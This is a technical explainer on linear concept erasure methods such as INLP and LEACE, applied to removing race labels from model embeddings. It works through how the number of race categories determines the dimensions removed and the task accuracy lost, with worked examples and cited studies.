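# Erasing race and ethnicity from representations: number of categories, dimensions removed and task performance lost

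## What it means to erase a race label from a representation

Concept erasure methods edit the internal vectors of a machine-learning model so that a chosen piece of information, such as the race of the person an input describes, can no longer be read from them. In linear concept erasure, this means only that no linear classifier, which uses weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, can predict the label better than a constant guess. Researchers use these methods for fairness and privacy, and to test whether a model relies on a piece of information.

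In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) pass chest X-rays through three frozen encoders, large image models whose weights they never change. Each encoder turns an image into a vector of 512 or 768 numbers, and a small classifier predicts fourteen diagnostic labels from that vector. The vector also contains information unrelated to diagnosis, such as race. Deep models can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although clinicians cannot see it there. *Reading Race* (2021) looked for the source of this signal, for example by clipping the brightest pixels to 60% intensity to remove bone density information, and by training models to predict race from the disease labels alone.

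A developer who wants a diagnostic classifier that cannot use race can leave the encoder unchanged and edit the vectors it produces. Someone must first decide whether to divide race in the dataset into two, four or nineteen categories, and this choice affects how many dimensions the edit deletes.

### Vectors, directions and projections

The vector is the model's representation, or embedding, of the input, and its *d* numbers are coordinates in a *d*-dimensional space. Two dimensions are enough to show what erasure does. If each patient is a dot on a sheet of paper, the dots of one group might lie mostly on the left and those of another mostly on the right. A linear classifier draws a straight line between the groups, in this case a vertical one. It computes how far each dot lies along an arrow at right angles to that line, and this arrow is the classifier's direction.

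To erase the group label, we slide every dot parallel to the arrow until it lands on the line. This is called a projection, and the line is the classifier's null space, meaning the set of points to which it gives a score of zero. Because every dot now gets the same score, the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. The dots could previously differ in two ways, but now they can differ only in height. The projection also removes anything else that varied from left to right. If the patients on the left also had pneumonia more often, a diagnostic classifier has lost that clue too.

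Deleting one direction from a 768-dimensional representation leaves 767 dimensions. Several directions span a subspace, which is a flat sheet or its higher-dimensional counterpart. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions in which they vary. The rank removed is the number of independent directions that an eraser deletes, so deleting the same direction twice removes only one dimension.

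### A race label is a list

The data records race as a position in a list of categories, or taxonomy. In one-hot encoding, the label has one slot per category, with a 1 in the person's category and 0 in the others. If the list is African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian, an Asian person's label is 0, 1, 0, 0. The arithmetic of erasure works equally well whether or not the categories are sensible.

*TEMPER* (2026), a paper on attribute leakage from face vectors, uses "ethnicity" to mean the four groups listed above, which come from the face-recognition benchmark RFW. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies hate-speech detection on tweets whose authors are labelled white or other. According to *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020), a face-analysis program, Face++, inferred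 those labels from profile photos. Three annotators then checked 50 users per language, and the program matched their majority vote on race 88.4% of the time. The annotators were also guessing from the photos, so their votes are not ground truth either.

White/other is a coarse taxonomy, with few, broad categories, and RFW's list is finer. A finer taxonomy refines a coarse one if it only splits the existing categories. RFW's list would refine white/other if everyone labelled Caucasian counted as white and nobody else did, which is hard to guarantee when different people made the two sets of labels.

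Researchers can shorten a list of race categories by merging categories or by dropping people. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) starts from tweets that earlier researchers had matched to census figures for four groups: non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. A statistical model estimates how much of each user's language belongs to each group. The analysis keeps only users who score at least 80% on the Black or the white language model and at most 10% on the Hispanic and Asian ones combined. This leaves 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones. The labels therefore describe language use, as the word "aligned" indicates, and an eraser fitted to them puts no constraint on anyone excluded from the sample.

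Even a single study can use two lists of race categories. Askari and Golnari leave out "Unknown" and "Other" when they measure how strongly X-ray vectors encode race, but they give every observed category its own column when they fit their eraser. The eraser can therefore remove a dimension for "Unknown", even though that label doesn't identify a racial group.

### Why averages decide the matter

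The class mean of a category is the average of the vectors of everyone who carries that label. It is the only property of the groups that linear erasure depends on, because a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's class mean. This equality holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If all the class means coincide, every linear score has the same average in every group.

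*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the eraser of that name, proves that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness. This holds for any convex loss, a class of error measures that includes the one used in logistic regression. The converse also holds, so if no linear predictor beats the constant guess, the class means must be equal.

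The list of categories determines which group differences an eraser removes. An eraser fitted to white/other makes the mean for white authors equal to the mean for all other authors. Black and Asian authors within "other" can still have different means, and a linear classifier trained with a finer list could still tell them apart. Equalizing the means of more groups also requires removing more directions. Removing the direction that joins two class means is enough to make them equal, while three class means generally form a triangle, which requires removing two directions. LEACE removes at most one direction fewer than the number of categories.

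### From a gender direction to LEACE

Linear erasure began with gender and two categories. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked on 300-dimensional word vectors from a model trained on Google News. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences. Their "neutralize" step projected this direction out of words that should be gender-neutral. They wrote the algorithm for sets of words and subspaces of any dimension so that it could also handle racial or religious bias. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) credits them with the hypothesis that models represent concepts in linear subspaces (the linear subspace hypothesis), which supports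 much of the later work.

Ten hand-picked pairs miss a good deal. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data choose the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, which makes that classifier useless.
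3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats guessing the most common label, or after a fixed number of rounds.

INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses, because a label usually leaves traces in many directions and a classifier can use the next best one once the best is gone. Each new classifier's direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so every round removes a new direction. On word vectors, ten rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%.

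When the label has two values, the representation loses one dimension in each round of erasure. With *k* categories, the classifier has *k* sets of weights, so a round can remove up to *k* dimensions. In a test on web biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 successive classifiers to hide binary gender in 768-dimensional vectors from BERT, a language model. Accuracy at predicting the person's occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

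RLACE (2022) trains a projection against an adversary trained to predict the label. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) uses only averages and covariances, without a classifier. It first whitens the vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, with no correlations between directions. It then deletes the directions along which the rescaled vectors vary together with the one-hot labels, and undoes the rescaling. This makes the class means equal. Among all affine edits (a linear map plus a shift) that do so, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

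*LEACE* compares its method with INLP for erasing part of speech, a label with 18 tags, again from BERT vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Loss beyond what hiding the label requires is called collateral damage, and on these figures it accounts for most of what INLP deleted.

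### Dimensions removed, task performance lost, label information left

Erasure experiments measure three quantities that are easily confused. The rank removed is the number of dimensions erased. Task performance lost is the drop in accuracy on whatever the vectors are used for, such as diagnosis or sentiment. Leakage is the accuracy with which a newly trained classifier, often a nonlinear one, recovers the label after erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports all three for LEACE on several datasets, using a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, to measure leakage. Its "race" label for tweets distinguishes African-American English from Standard American English, so it too describes language use.

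| Data and erased label | Dimensions, before and after | Task measure, before and after | MLP accuracy on the label, before and after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, race (2 values) | 300, 299 | Sentiment accuracy: 75.8%, 75.7% | 88.0%, 84.5% | 50.0% |
| Biographies, gender (2 values) | 768, 767 | Occupation accuracy: 80.0%, 79.8% | 99.4%, 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Word vectors, gender (3 values) | 300, 298 | Correlation with human similarity ratings: 0.70, 0.69 | 100.0%, 81.1% | 33.3% |

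On the tweets, LEACE removed one of the 300 dimensions and barely reduced sentiment accuracy, but the MLP could still identify race 84.5% of the time. Sentiment accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether an edit has erased race. When Saillenfest and Lemberger used their own nonlinear eraser and kept only 15 of the 300 dimensions, the MLP's accuracy on race fell to 56.8%, but sentiment accuracy also fell, to 67.4%.

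Task loss also depends on whether the task classifier is retrained after erasure. *LEACE* reports a larger loss than the table does on BERT vectors of biographies, again with binary gender erased. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but nearly doubled the remaining gap between men and women in how often it recognised their occupation correctly (from 0.084 to 0.158). The MLP in the table, trained on the erased vectors from the start, lost 0.2 points. Deleting one dimension thus appears to lower accuracy by anything from 0.2 to 2 points, so comparing task losses between papers means little unless we know which classifier each paper used and whether it was retrained.

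The values in the leakage column are high because linear guardedness only stops linear classifiers from predicting the label. Two groups can have the same average and still differ in shape. If one forms a tight cluster and the other a ring around it, no straight line separates them, but an MLP can learn a circle that does. INLP has the same limit. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still reached 85.0%. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

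The guarantee has limits even for linear classifiers. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it covers the data used to fit the eraser and does not automatically extend to new people. A fully trained logistic probe scores exactly at chance on that data by construction, so a developer cannot use the score to judge whether the erasure works for patients at another hospital. The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which a linear classifier cannot predict gender across all professions together but can among nurses.

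If the developer with the X-rays puts a linear classifier on top of the erased vectors, its average score will be the same in every listed racial group, at least on the fitting data. Linear guardedness does not guarantee this for MLPs, which Askari and Golnari also train on their vectors.

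## Theory: how many dimensions a set of categories takes away

Linear erasure has to make the class means equal, so the number of dimensions it removes depends on the relative positions of those means. This number follows from a theorem in *LEACE* that also applies to other linear erasers.

### The LEACE theorem

Let *X* be the representation of a randomly chosen person, with *d* coordinates, and let *Z* be that person's one-hot label, with one slot for each of *k* non-empty categories. The cross-covariance matrix *C* has a row for each coordinate and a column for each category. Each entry is the covariance between a coordinate of *X* and a category's slot in *Z*. A positive entry means that the category's members score above average on that coordinate.

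*LEACE* proves that these statements are equivalent:

1. *X* linearly guards *Z* (no linear predictor beats the best constant guess).
2. Every class mean equals the overall mean.
3. Every entry of *C* is zero.

The second and third statements are equivalent by a line of algebra. Write pⱼ for the share of people in category *j*, μⱼ for their class mean and μ for the overall mean. Column *j* of *C* is then

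pⱼ (μⱼ − μ).

Since pⱼ is positive, the column is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

If all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss, which is what guardedness requires. A linear predictor gives each person one score per category, and a group's average scores are the scores at its class mean. Equal class means therefore give every group the same average scores. By Jensen's inequality, a group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at its average scores, so a constant predictor that gave everyone those scores would do at least as well.

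To prove the converse, we need only consider cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. If a constant guess is the best linear predictor, it must give each category a probability equal to its share, pⱼ. No small change to the weights can lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. For category *j*, this derivative is the average of (pⱼ − Zⱼ)*X*, which is column *j* of *C* with its sign reversed, so every column of *C* is zero.

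### The formula

An affine eraser turns a vector *x* into *Px* + *b*, where *P* is a matrix and *b* a fixed shift. The erased vectors have cross-covariance *PC* with the label, so the eraser achieves guardedness exactly when *PC* = 0. In other words, *P* has to send every difference μⱼ − μ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the matrix of all zeros, which destroys everything else too. LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors least on average:

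r(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺ Π *W* (*x* − μ)

Here *W* is the whitening matrix, *W*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by the columns of *WC*. Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector by subtracting μ, whitens it, keeps only the part in directions correlated with the label, unwhitens that part and subtracts it from the original vector.

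An example in *LEACE* shows why whitening helps. A vector's first coordinate and its label are independent coin flips, each equal to −1 or +1, and its second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate carries information about the label, so an orthogonal projection sets it to zero. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the label but partly predicts the second coordinate. Both edits remove one dimension and hide the label, but the mean squared distance the points move is half as large with LEACE.

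Whitening thus affects where the points land, but with or without whitening, the directions that disappear are those of the differences μⱼ − μ.

### Why *k* categories cost at most *k* − 1 dimensions

Any affine eraser that achieves guardedness must send the columns of *C* to zero, so it removes at least as many dimensions as *C* has independent columns, which is the rank of *C*. LEACE removes exactly that many, the minimum possible.

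Everyone belongs to exactly one category, so the *k* indicators add up to 1 for every person. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so the *k* columns of *C* add up to zero, and any one of them can be calculated from the others. The rank of *C* is therefore at most *k* − 1, and it also can't exceed *d*, the number of dimensions available.

Geometrically, the rank is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the class means. Erasing three categories removes two dimensions if their means form a triangle, but only one if they lie on a line. Erasing four usually removes three dimensions, because their means form a tetrahedron, but only two if the means lie in a plane. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for 18 part-of-speech tags, the maximum for that many categories.

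The same count appears in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023). Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses vectors into fewer dimensions while preserving as much of their variation as possible. The fair version also requires all groups to have the same mean after compression. With *m* groups, this still allows a representation of up to *d* − *m* + 1 dimensions, so the requirement removes at most *m* − 1.

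The size of a category has no effect on the number of dimensions removed. The share pⱼ scales a column of *C* without changing its direction, so a category with 0.1% of the patients can remove a dimension, as can one with half of them. The distance between the means doesn't matter either, as long as it isn't zero.

In practice, erasing a list of *k* categories nearly always removes the full *k* − 1 dimensions, if the representation has that many. Developers estimate the class means from a finite sample, so even if the true means lie on a line, the estimates will fall slightly off it. The fitted eraser then deletes extra directions that reflect only sampling noise, unless the software treats very small differences as zero.

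All this assumes that the eraser doesn't use a new person's label. *LEACE* also derives a version that does. When the labels are categories, this version subtracts the class mean from each person's vector and adds the overall mean, which makes the class means equal without deleting any direction. But a hospital would then have to enter every new patient's race to erase race from the diagnostic classifier's input.

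### Why INLP removes more

A round of INLP can delete up to *k* dimensions, one for each of the classifier's *k* sets of weights. That is one more than LEACE's maximum, because the sets of weights don't have to add up to zero. For example, all *k* sets can be independent if the software trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each category. The 360 dimensions that INLP deleted in the part-of-speech comparison come to 18 per round, one for each tag.

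A single round is usually not enough, because the direction that best separates two groups is rarely the direction that joins their means. Suppose that two equally large groups have their means at (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each group is normally distributed with uncorrelated coordinates, and the variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear classifier gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second, because it has half the variance. The classifier's direction is therefore (2, 1), while the line between the means has direction (1, 1).

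Projecting the points onto the classifier's null space brings the means closer but leaves them 0.4 apart in the first coordinate and 0.8 apart in the second. A new classifier can use this gap, so INLP runs another round and deletes the only direction left, which removes both dimensions in total. LEACE would have made the means equal by deleting only the direction (1, 1), keeping the other dimension.

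With *k* categories, INLP can delete up to *n* × *k* dimensions in *n* rounds. Each round can remove more dimensions when there are more categories, and the procedure does not cap the total at *k* − 1.

INLP can also stop too early. Ravfogel and colleagues count a label as guarded when no classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common category. If 90% of patients are white, the most likely answer may be "white" for every patient, even though the class means differ and some patients are clearly more likely than others to be Black. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, but the loss used in the LEACE theorem does, because it falls whenever a classifier assigns better probabilities. The problem matters more when one category is large and several are small, as is common for race.

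### Splitting a category

When a finer list splits the categories of a coarse one, the indicator for each coarse category is the sum of the indicators for its parts. For example, if "non-white" consists of Black and Asian people, its indicator is the Black indicator plus the Asian one. Covariances add in the same way, so the "non-white" column of *C* is the sum of the Black and Asian columns.

An eraser that sends the fine columns to zero also sends their sum to zero, so erasing the fine label always guards the coarse one. Erasing the coarse label can leave the fine one unguarded, because nonzero columns can sum to zero.

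Each coarse column is a sum of fine ones, so the fine columns span every direction that the coarse ones do. Splitting categories therefore either increases the rank removed or leaves it unchanged. Splitting one category into *m* parts adds at most *m* − 1 dimensions. It adds none if the parts have the same mean, or if their means differ only in directions that the coarse eraser already deletes.

### Three groups in three dimensions

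Suppose a representation has three coordinates, with the white mean at (0, 0, 0), the Black mean at (2, 0, 0) and the Asian mean at (0, 2, 0). There are as many Black people as Asian people, and each group spreads equally in all directions around its mean.

The non-white mean is halfway between the Black and Asian means, at (1, 1, 0). An eraser fitted to white/non-white deletes the direction from the white mean to this point. Measured from the white mean, the Black mean is then at (1, −1, 0) and the Asian mean at (−1, 1, 0). Their average now equals the white mean, so a linear classifier can't separate white from non-white. But the Black and Asian means are still about 2.8 apart, exactly as before, and a linear classifier trained on three categories can still use that difference.

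A three-way eraser has to remove both the direction from the white mean to the Black mean and the direction from the white mean to the Asian mean. These two directions span the plane of the first two coordinates, so removing them leaves only the third coordinate, where all three means are equal.

If the Asian mean is instead at (−2, 0, 0), the non-white mean, which is the average of the Black and Asian means, equals the white mean. *C* is then zero for the binary label, so the binary eraser removes nothing, and the Black and Asian means remain 4 apart. A three-way eraser removes one dimension, since all three means lie on a line.

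The finer list can also remove no extra dimensions. If the Asian mean is at (4, 0, 0), the binary eraser deletes the first coordinate, which happens to make the Black and Asian means equal too.

| Asian mean | Non-white mean | Dimensions removed, white/non-white | Black and Asian means afterwards | Dimensions removed, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | different | 2 |
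| (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | different | 1 |
| (4, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | equal | 1 |

The exact cancellation in the second row is unlikely in real data. The white and non-white means estimated from a sample would differ by a small random amount, so the eraser would delete a dimension in a more or less arbitrary direction.

A more practical weakness of the coarse eraser is that it depends on the mix of people inside each category. Suppose a second hospital has the same group means as in the first row of the table, but three Black patients for every Asian patient. Its non-white mean is (1.5, 0.5, 0) before erasure. The white/non-white eraser fitted at the first hospital would leave that mean (0.5, −0.5, 0) from the white mean, so a linear classifier could again tell white from non-white patients. The three-way eraser would still work, because it makes all three group means equal whatever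 the groups' shares.

### Simplices and hierarchies in language models

Research on language models has produced a similar result. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) concluded that the vectors for a simple set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a simplex. This is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four, so a simplex with *k* corners has *k* − 1 dimensions. Their poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, states the condition that for any way of dividing probability among the categories, some vector must make the model produce that division.

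Park and colleagues also argued that the model represents levels of a hierarchy at right angles, so the step from "animal" to "mammal", for example, should be orthogonal to the vector for "animal". They tested both ideas on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. If the model represented race categories this way, splitting a category would always add new directions.

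The evidence for a special geometry of categories is weaker than it first looked. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the same shapes and right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the hierarchy more simply, by the fact that words close together in WordNet occur near each other more often in text. From this they derive that the main directions of variation separate broad branches first and finer ones later, and they find this pattern in both Gemma and word2vec, a much simpler word-embedding method. On their account, the right angles are only approximate.

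The erasure rules don't depend on how this debate turns out, because they concern class means and hold whether or not any angles are right angles. Park and colleagues define their vectors differently, by how the vectors change a model's output.

### Lists that cut across each other

In many pairs of race taxonomies, neither list is a refinement of the other. One might place people of Middle Eastern descent under "white" and the other under "Asian". Erasing one label then doesn't guarantee that the other is erased, and the longer list needn't remove more dimensions. Erasing four categories whose mean representations coincide removes no dimensions, while erasing a two-category list that divides the same people differently can remove one.

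To erase both labels, a developer can give the eraser both sets of indicators or treat each combination of the two labels as a separate category. The same options apply to two different attributes, such as race and gender.

Suppose one attribute has *a* values and the other has *b*. If the developer keeps the attributes separate and puts their indicators side by side, *C* has *a* + *b* columns. The columns for each attribute add up to zero, so the eraser removes at most (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) dimensions. Kleindessner and colleagues give the same limit for fair PCA, for any number of attributes. If the developer instead crosses the attributes, there are *ab* categories, such as "Black women" and "white men", and the eraser removes up to *ab* − 1 dimensions.

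With four racial groups and two genders, erasure removes at most 4 dimensions if the labels are separate and 7 if they are crossed. With five racial groups, two genders and four age bands, the limits are 8 and 39.

Each category in the crossed list specifies both race and gender, so erasing the list guards each attribute as well as their combinations. Erasing with separate race and gender labels can leave the combinations exposed. For example, suppose four groups are of equal size, with white men and Black women averaging (1, 0, 0) and white women and Black men averaging (−1, 0, 0). The means for white people, Black people, men and women are then all zero, so an eraser with separate labels removes nothing, and a linear classifier could still score white men systematically higher than Black men. Crossed erasure removes this difference by deleting the first coordinate.

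Removing extra dimensions for combinations of race and gender is unnecessary if the two effects add up, meaning that the difference between the Black and white means is the same for men as for women. The means of the combined groups then span no more directions than those of the separate labels, so an eraser fitted to the separate labels erases the combinations too. A developer can check this by comparing the group differences before choosing a list of categories.

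### Select all that apply

If a form lets people tick several race boxes, a label can contain more than one 1. The indicators then no longer add up to the same number for everyone, so with *k* boxes the eraser can remove up to *k* dimensions rather than *k* − 1. The same limit applies to *k* separate two-valued attributes, because erasing each one removes at most one dimension.

The LEACE formula still works, because *LEACE* extends it to labels with arbitrary numerical values. For the label as a whole, the guarantee then covers only least-squares prediction. But the full theorem applies to each box separately, because each box is an ordinary two-category label. After erasure, people who ticked any given box, such as "Black", have the same mean representation as people who didn't.

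This does not guarantee that people who ticked both "Black" and "white" have the same mean as people who ticked only one of them. For that, the developer has to make every combination of boxes a category. Five boxes allow 31 combinations if everyone ticks at least one, so erasure then removes up to 30 dimensions instead of up to 5.

Putting everyone who ticked several boxes into a single category, "two or more races", removes fewer dimensions. Five boxes then become six categories, so erasure removes at most 5 dimensions. This is the same limit as for separate boxes, but the guarantee differs. Someone who ticked "Black" and "white" no longer counts towards the Black mean, and the eraser equalizes only the overall average of the many combinations in the new category.

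### When erasure leaves only a constant

If the differences between the class means span every dimension of the representation, the eraser has to remove all the information in it. In the formula, Π then keeps the entire whitened vector, so LEACE subtracts all of *x* − μ from *x* and every person ends up with the same vector, μ. This would happen in the three-group example if the representation had only its first two coordinates, because the white, Black and Asian means form a triangle, so the differences between them span the plane.

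Erasing a list of categories can remove every dimension of a *d*-dimensional representation only if the list has at least *d* + 1 entries. For a 768-dimensional representation that means 769 categories, far more than an ordinary race taxonomy has. Erasing even nineteen categories removes at most 18 dimensions. The risk is greater when crossed labels are erased from a small representation. Erasing the 40 combinations of race, gender and age can remove 39 dimensions, which is enough to wipe out a 32-dimensional representation.

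Labels with many numerical values can reach the limit more easily. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) show this with a calculation in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*. They study what a medical model learns from raw data beyond the features that experts select, and they treat the whole vector of expert features as the label to erase. In their example, the raw representation consists of four independent factors. The expert vector contains one factor exactly and noisy copies of the other three, one with a correlation of 0.7 and two with correlations of 0.3.

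All four factors covary with the expert vector, so *C* has rank four and exact LEACE maps every representation to zero, which is the overall mean here. Linear guardedness requires every covariance to be zero, so LEACE removes a full dimension for each of the two weakly correlated factors, just as it does for the one that the vectors share exactly.

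## Theory: what the removed dimensions cost

The loss in task performance depends on how many dimensions are removed, how much variation they held, and how much the task relied on them.

### How far the vectors move

To erase a label, LEACE subtracts *W*⁺ Π *W* (*x* − μ) from each vector. In whitened coordinates every direction has a variance of 1, so a *d*-dimensional representation has *d* units of variance and LEACE removes one unit per deleted direction. With *k* categories it normally removes this share of the total:

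(*k* − 1) / *d*

In ordinary coordinates the directions have unequal variances. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the original vectors, and call the subspace onto which Π projects the race subspace. If *u*₁, …, *u*_q are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the mean squared change is

E‖r(*X*) − *X*‖² = *u*₁ᵀΣ*u*₁ + … + *u*_qᵀΣ*u*_q

Each term is the variance of the original vectors along one of those directions. The part LEACE removes is uncorrelated with the part it leaves, so the sum also equals the drop in total variance.

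Suppose a representation has ten uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a variance of 91 and the others with a variance of 1 each. An eraser that deletes one direction removes 10% of the whitened variance. If the racial groups differ only in the first coordinate, the deletion also removes 91% of the ordinary variance, but if they differ only in the second, it removes 1%. The loss of ordinary variance matters when the vectors are used at their existing scale, as in a search for similar images. A classifier that can rescale its inputs freely is affected only by the loss of whitened variance.

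The table gives the shares for a 768-dimensional representation, assuming that each INLP round deletes one dimension when there are two categories and *k* dimensions otherwise, as happened in the part-of-speech experiment.

| Categories | Dimensions removed by LEACE | Share | Dimensions removed by 20 INLP rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.13% | 20 | 2.6% |
| 7 | 6 | 0.78% | 140 | 18.2% |
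| 19 | 18 | 2.3% | 380 | 49.5% |

When the number of categories rises from two to nineteen, LEACE removes 17 more dimensions and INLP removes 360 more. Even with nineteen race categories, LEACE removes only 18 dimensions in total, but task performance can still drop substantially if the task depends on them.

### What a refitted task classifier loses

The drop in task performance can be calculated exactly when the task predictor is a least-squares regression that the developer refits on the erased vectors. Let *Y* be the task label, such as a severity score, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Let *t* be the whitened task vector, whose entries are the covariances of *Y* with each whitened coordinate.

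The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the entries of *t* are also the best regression weights. The share of the variance in *Y* that the regression explains, its R², is ‖*t*‖². After erasure, the regression can use only directions at right angles to the race subspace. It therefore loses the part of *t* that lies inside that subspace, Πt, and keeps the rest. By Pythagoras' theorem,

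R² lost = ‖Π*t*‖²

With two categories, the race subspace is a single direction. A person's position along it, their race score, is the best linear prediction of their race from their vector, apart from scale. The R² lost is the squared correlation between this score and the task label. With more categories, the loss is the R² from regressing the task label on all the race scores together.

Erasure can therefore reduce performance on a task even if the task's label is independent of race. Suppose a one-dimensional representation equals *Y* + *Z*, where *Y* (the task label) and *Z* (race) are independent coin flips, each −1 or +1. The representation explains half the variance in *Y*, but it also predicts race, so LEACE has to delete it, and the R² for *Y* falls from 0.5 to 0.

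Suppose that a regression on 768-dimensional vectors has an R² of 0.50. An eraser fitted to white/non-white deletes one direction, along which *t* has a component of 0.10, so R² falls by 0.10², or 0.010. An eraser fitted to seven categories that subdivide those two deletes the same direction and five more. If the components of *t* along those five are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the total loss is 0.065, or 13% of what the regression explained. For another task, with components of 0.01 along all five, deleting them lowers R² by only another 0.0005.

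| Categories | Dimensions removed | R² lost, first task | R² lost, second task | R² lost on average, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.065 | 0.0105 | 0.0039 |

The last column is a useful baseline. A random direction in the whitened space contains on average 1/*d* of the squared length of *t*, because no direction is favoured. Removing a random subspace with *k* − 1 dimensions therefore eliminates on average (*k* − 1)/*d* of the explained variance. For nineteen categories, the average loss is 2.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A loss of 10% would be far too large to attribute to the number of dimensions.

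*LEACE* erased part of speech from the input to every layer of language models and, as a control, erased random subspaces of the same rank. For Meta's LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte of text both without erasure and with random erasure, but erasing part of speech raised it to 1.73. For the smallest model, Pythia 160M, random erasure raised the loss from 0.90 to 0.99, and erasing part of speech raised it to 2.79. Part of speech matters a great deal for predicting the next word, so this is close to a worst case. I expect race to overlap much less with most diagnostic tasks, but we would need data as well as the formula to know.

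### Erasers that delete the same directions

LEACE is one of many erasers that make the class means equal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which introduced the eraser SPLINCE, proves that if two of these erasers have the same null space, meaning that they send the same directions to zero, a linear task classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one.

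A reversible linear map turns one set of erased vectors into the other. Any scores that weights on the first set can produce, weights on the second set can also produce, and vice versa. Refitting on either set therefore gives the same best scoring rule.

A developer who refits without a penalty gains nothing from LEACE's whitening, because an orthogonal projection with the same null space loses the same ‖Π*t*‖². The class means determine the smallest null space that achieves guardedness, so for a given list of categories, no affine eraser can lose less.

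Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises large weights, and two erasers can leave the same information at different scales. In the coin-flip example from *LEACE*, orthogonal projection turns the vector into (*a*, 0) and LEACE turns it into (*a*, *a*), where *a* is the first coordinate.

Suppose the task is to predict *a*. Without a penalty, both versions allow a perfect prediction. If we add 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, the best prediction after orthogonal projection shrinks to 0.67*a*, with an error of 0.11. After LEACE, the regression can spread the weight over two coordinates, which lowers the penalty, so the best prediction is 0.8*a*, with an error of 0.04. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports that the gap between erasers vanishes as the regularisation is reduced.

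The choice of eraser also matters if the task classifier is frozen, because the classifier isn't retrained on the new vectors. In the same example, a frozen classifier that used only the second coordinate would give everyone a score of zero after orthogonal projection, but would give each person a score of *a* after LEACE.

If a least-squares regression was originally fitted without a penalty, its old weights are already optimal on the LEACE-erased vectors, so the frozen version also loses exactly ‖Π*t*‖². This doesn't hold exactly for logistic regression, which is one possible reason why refitting the occupation classifier raised its accuracy by 0.8 points.

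The language-model experiment in *LEACE* shows how large the difference can be with frozen weights. It compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects orthogonally and, given the same vectors, deletes the same directions. On LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. A predictor using only token frequencies would score 2.90. Not all of the difference between SAL and LEACE is due to whitening, because SAL also lacks the shift that keeps the average vector in place.

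### How INLP deletes features that correlate with race

The theorem's guarantee of equal losses does not cover INLP, because INLP usually removes more dimensions than necessary. The extra directions come from classifiers trained to predict race, which will use anything that correlates with race, including features needed for the task.

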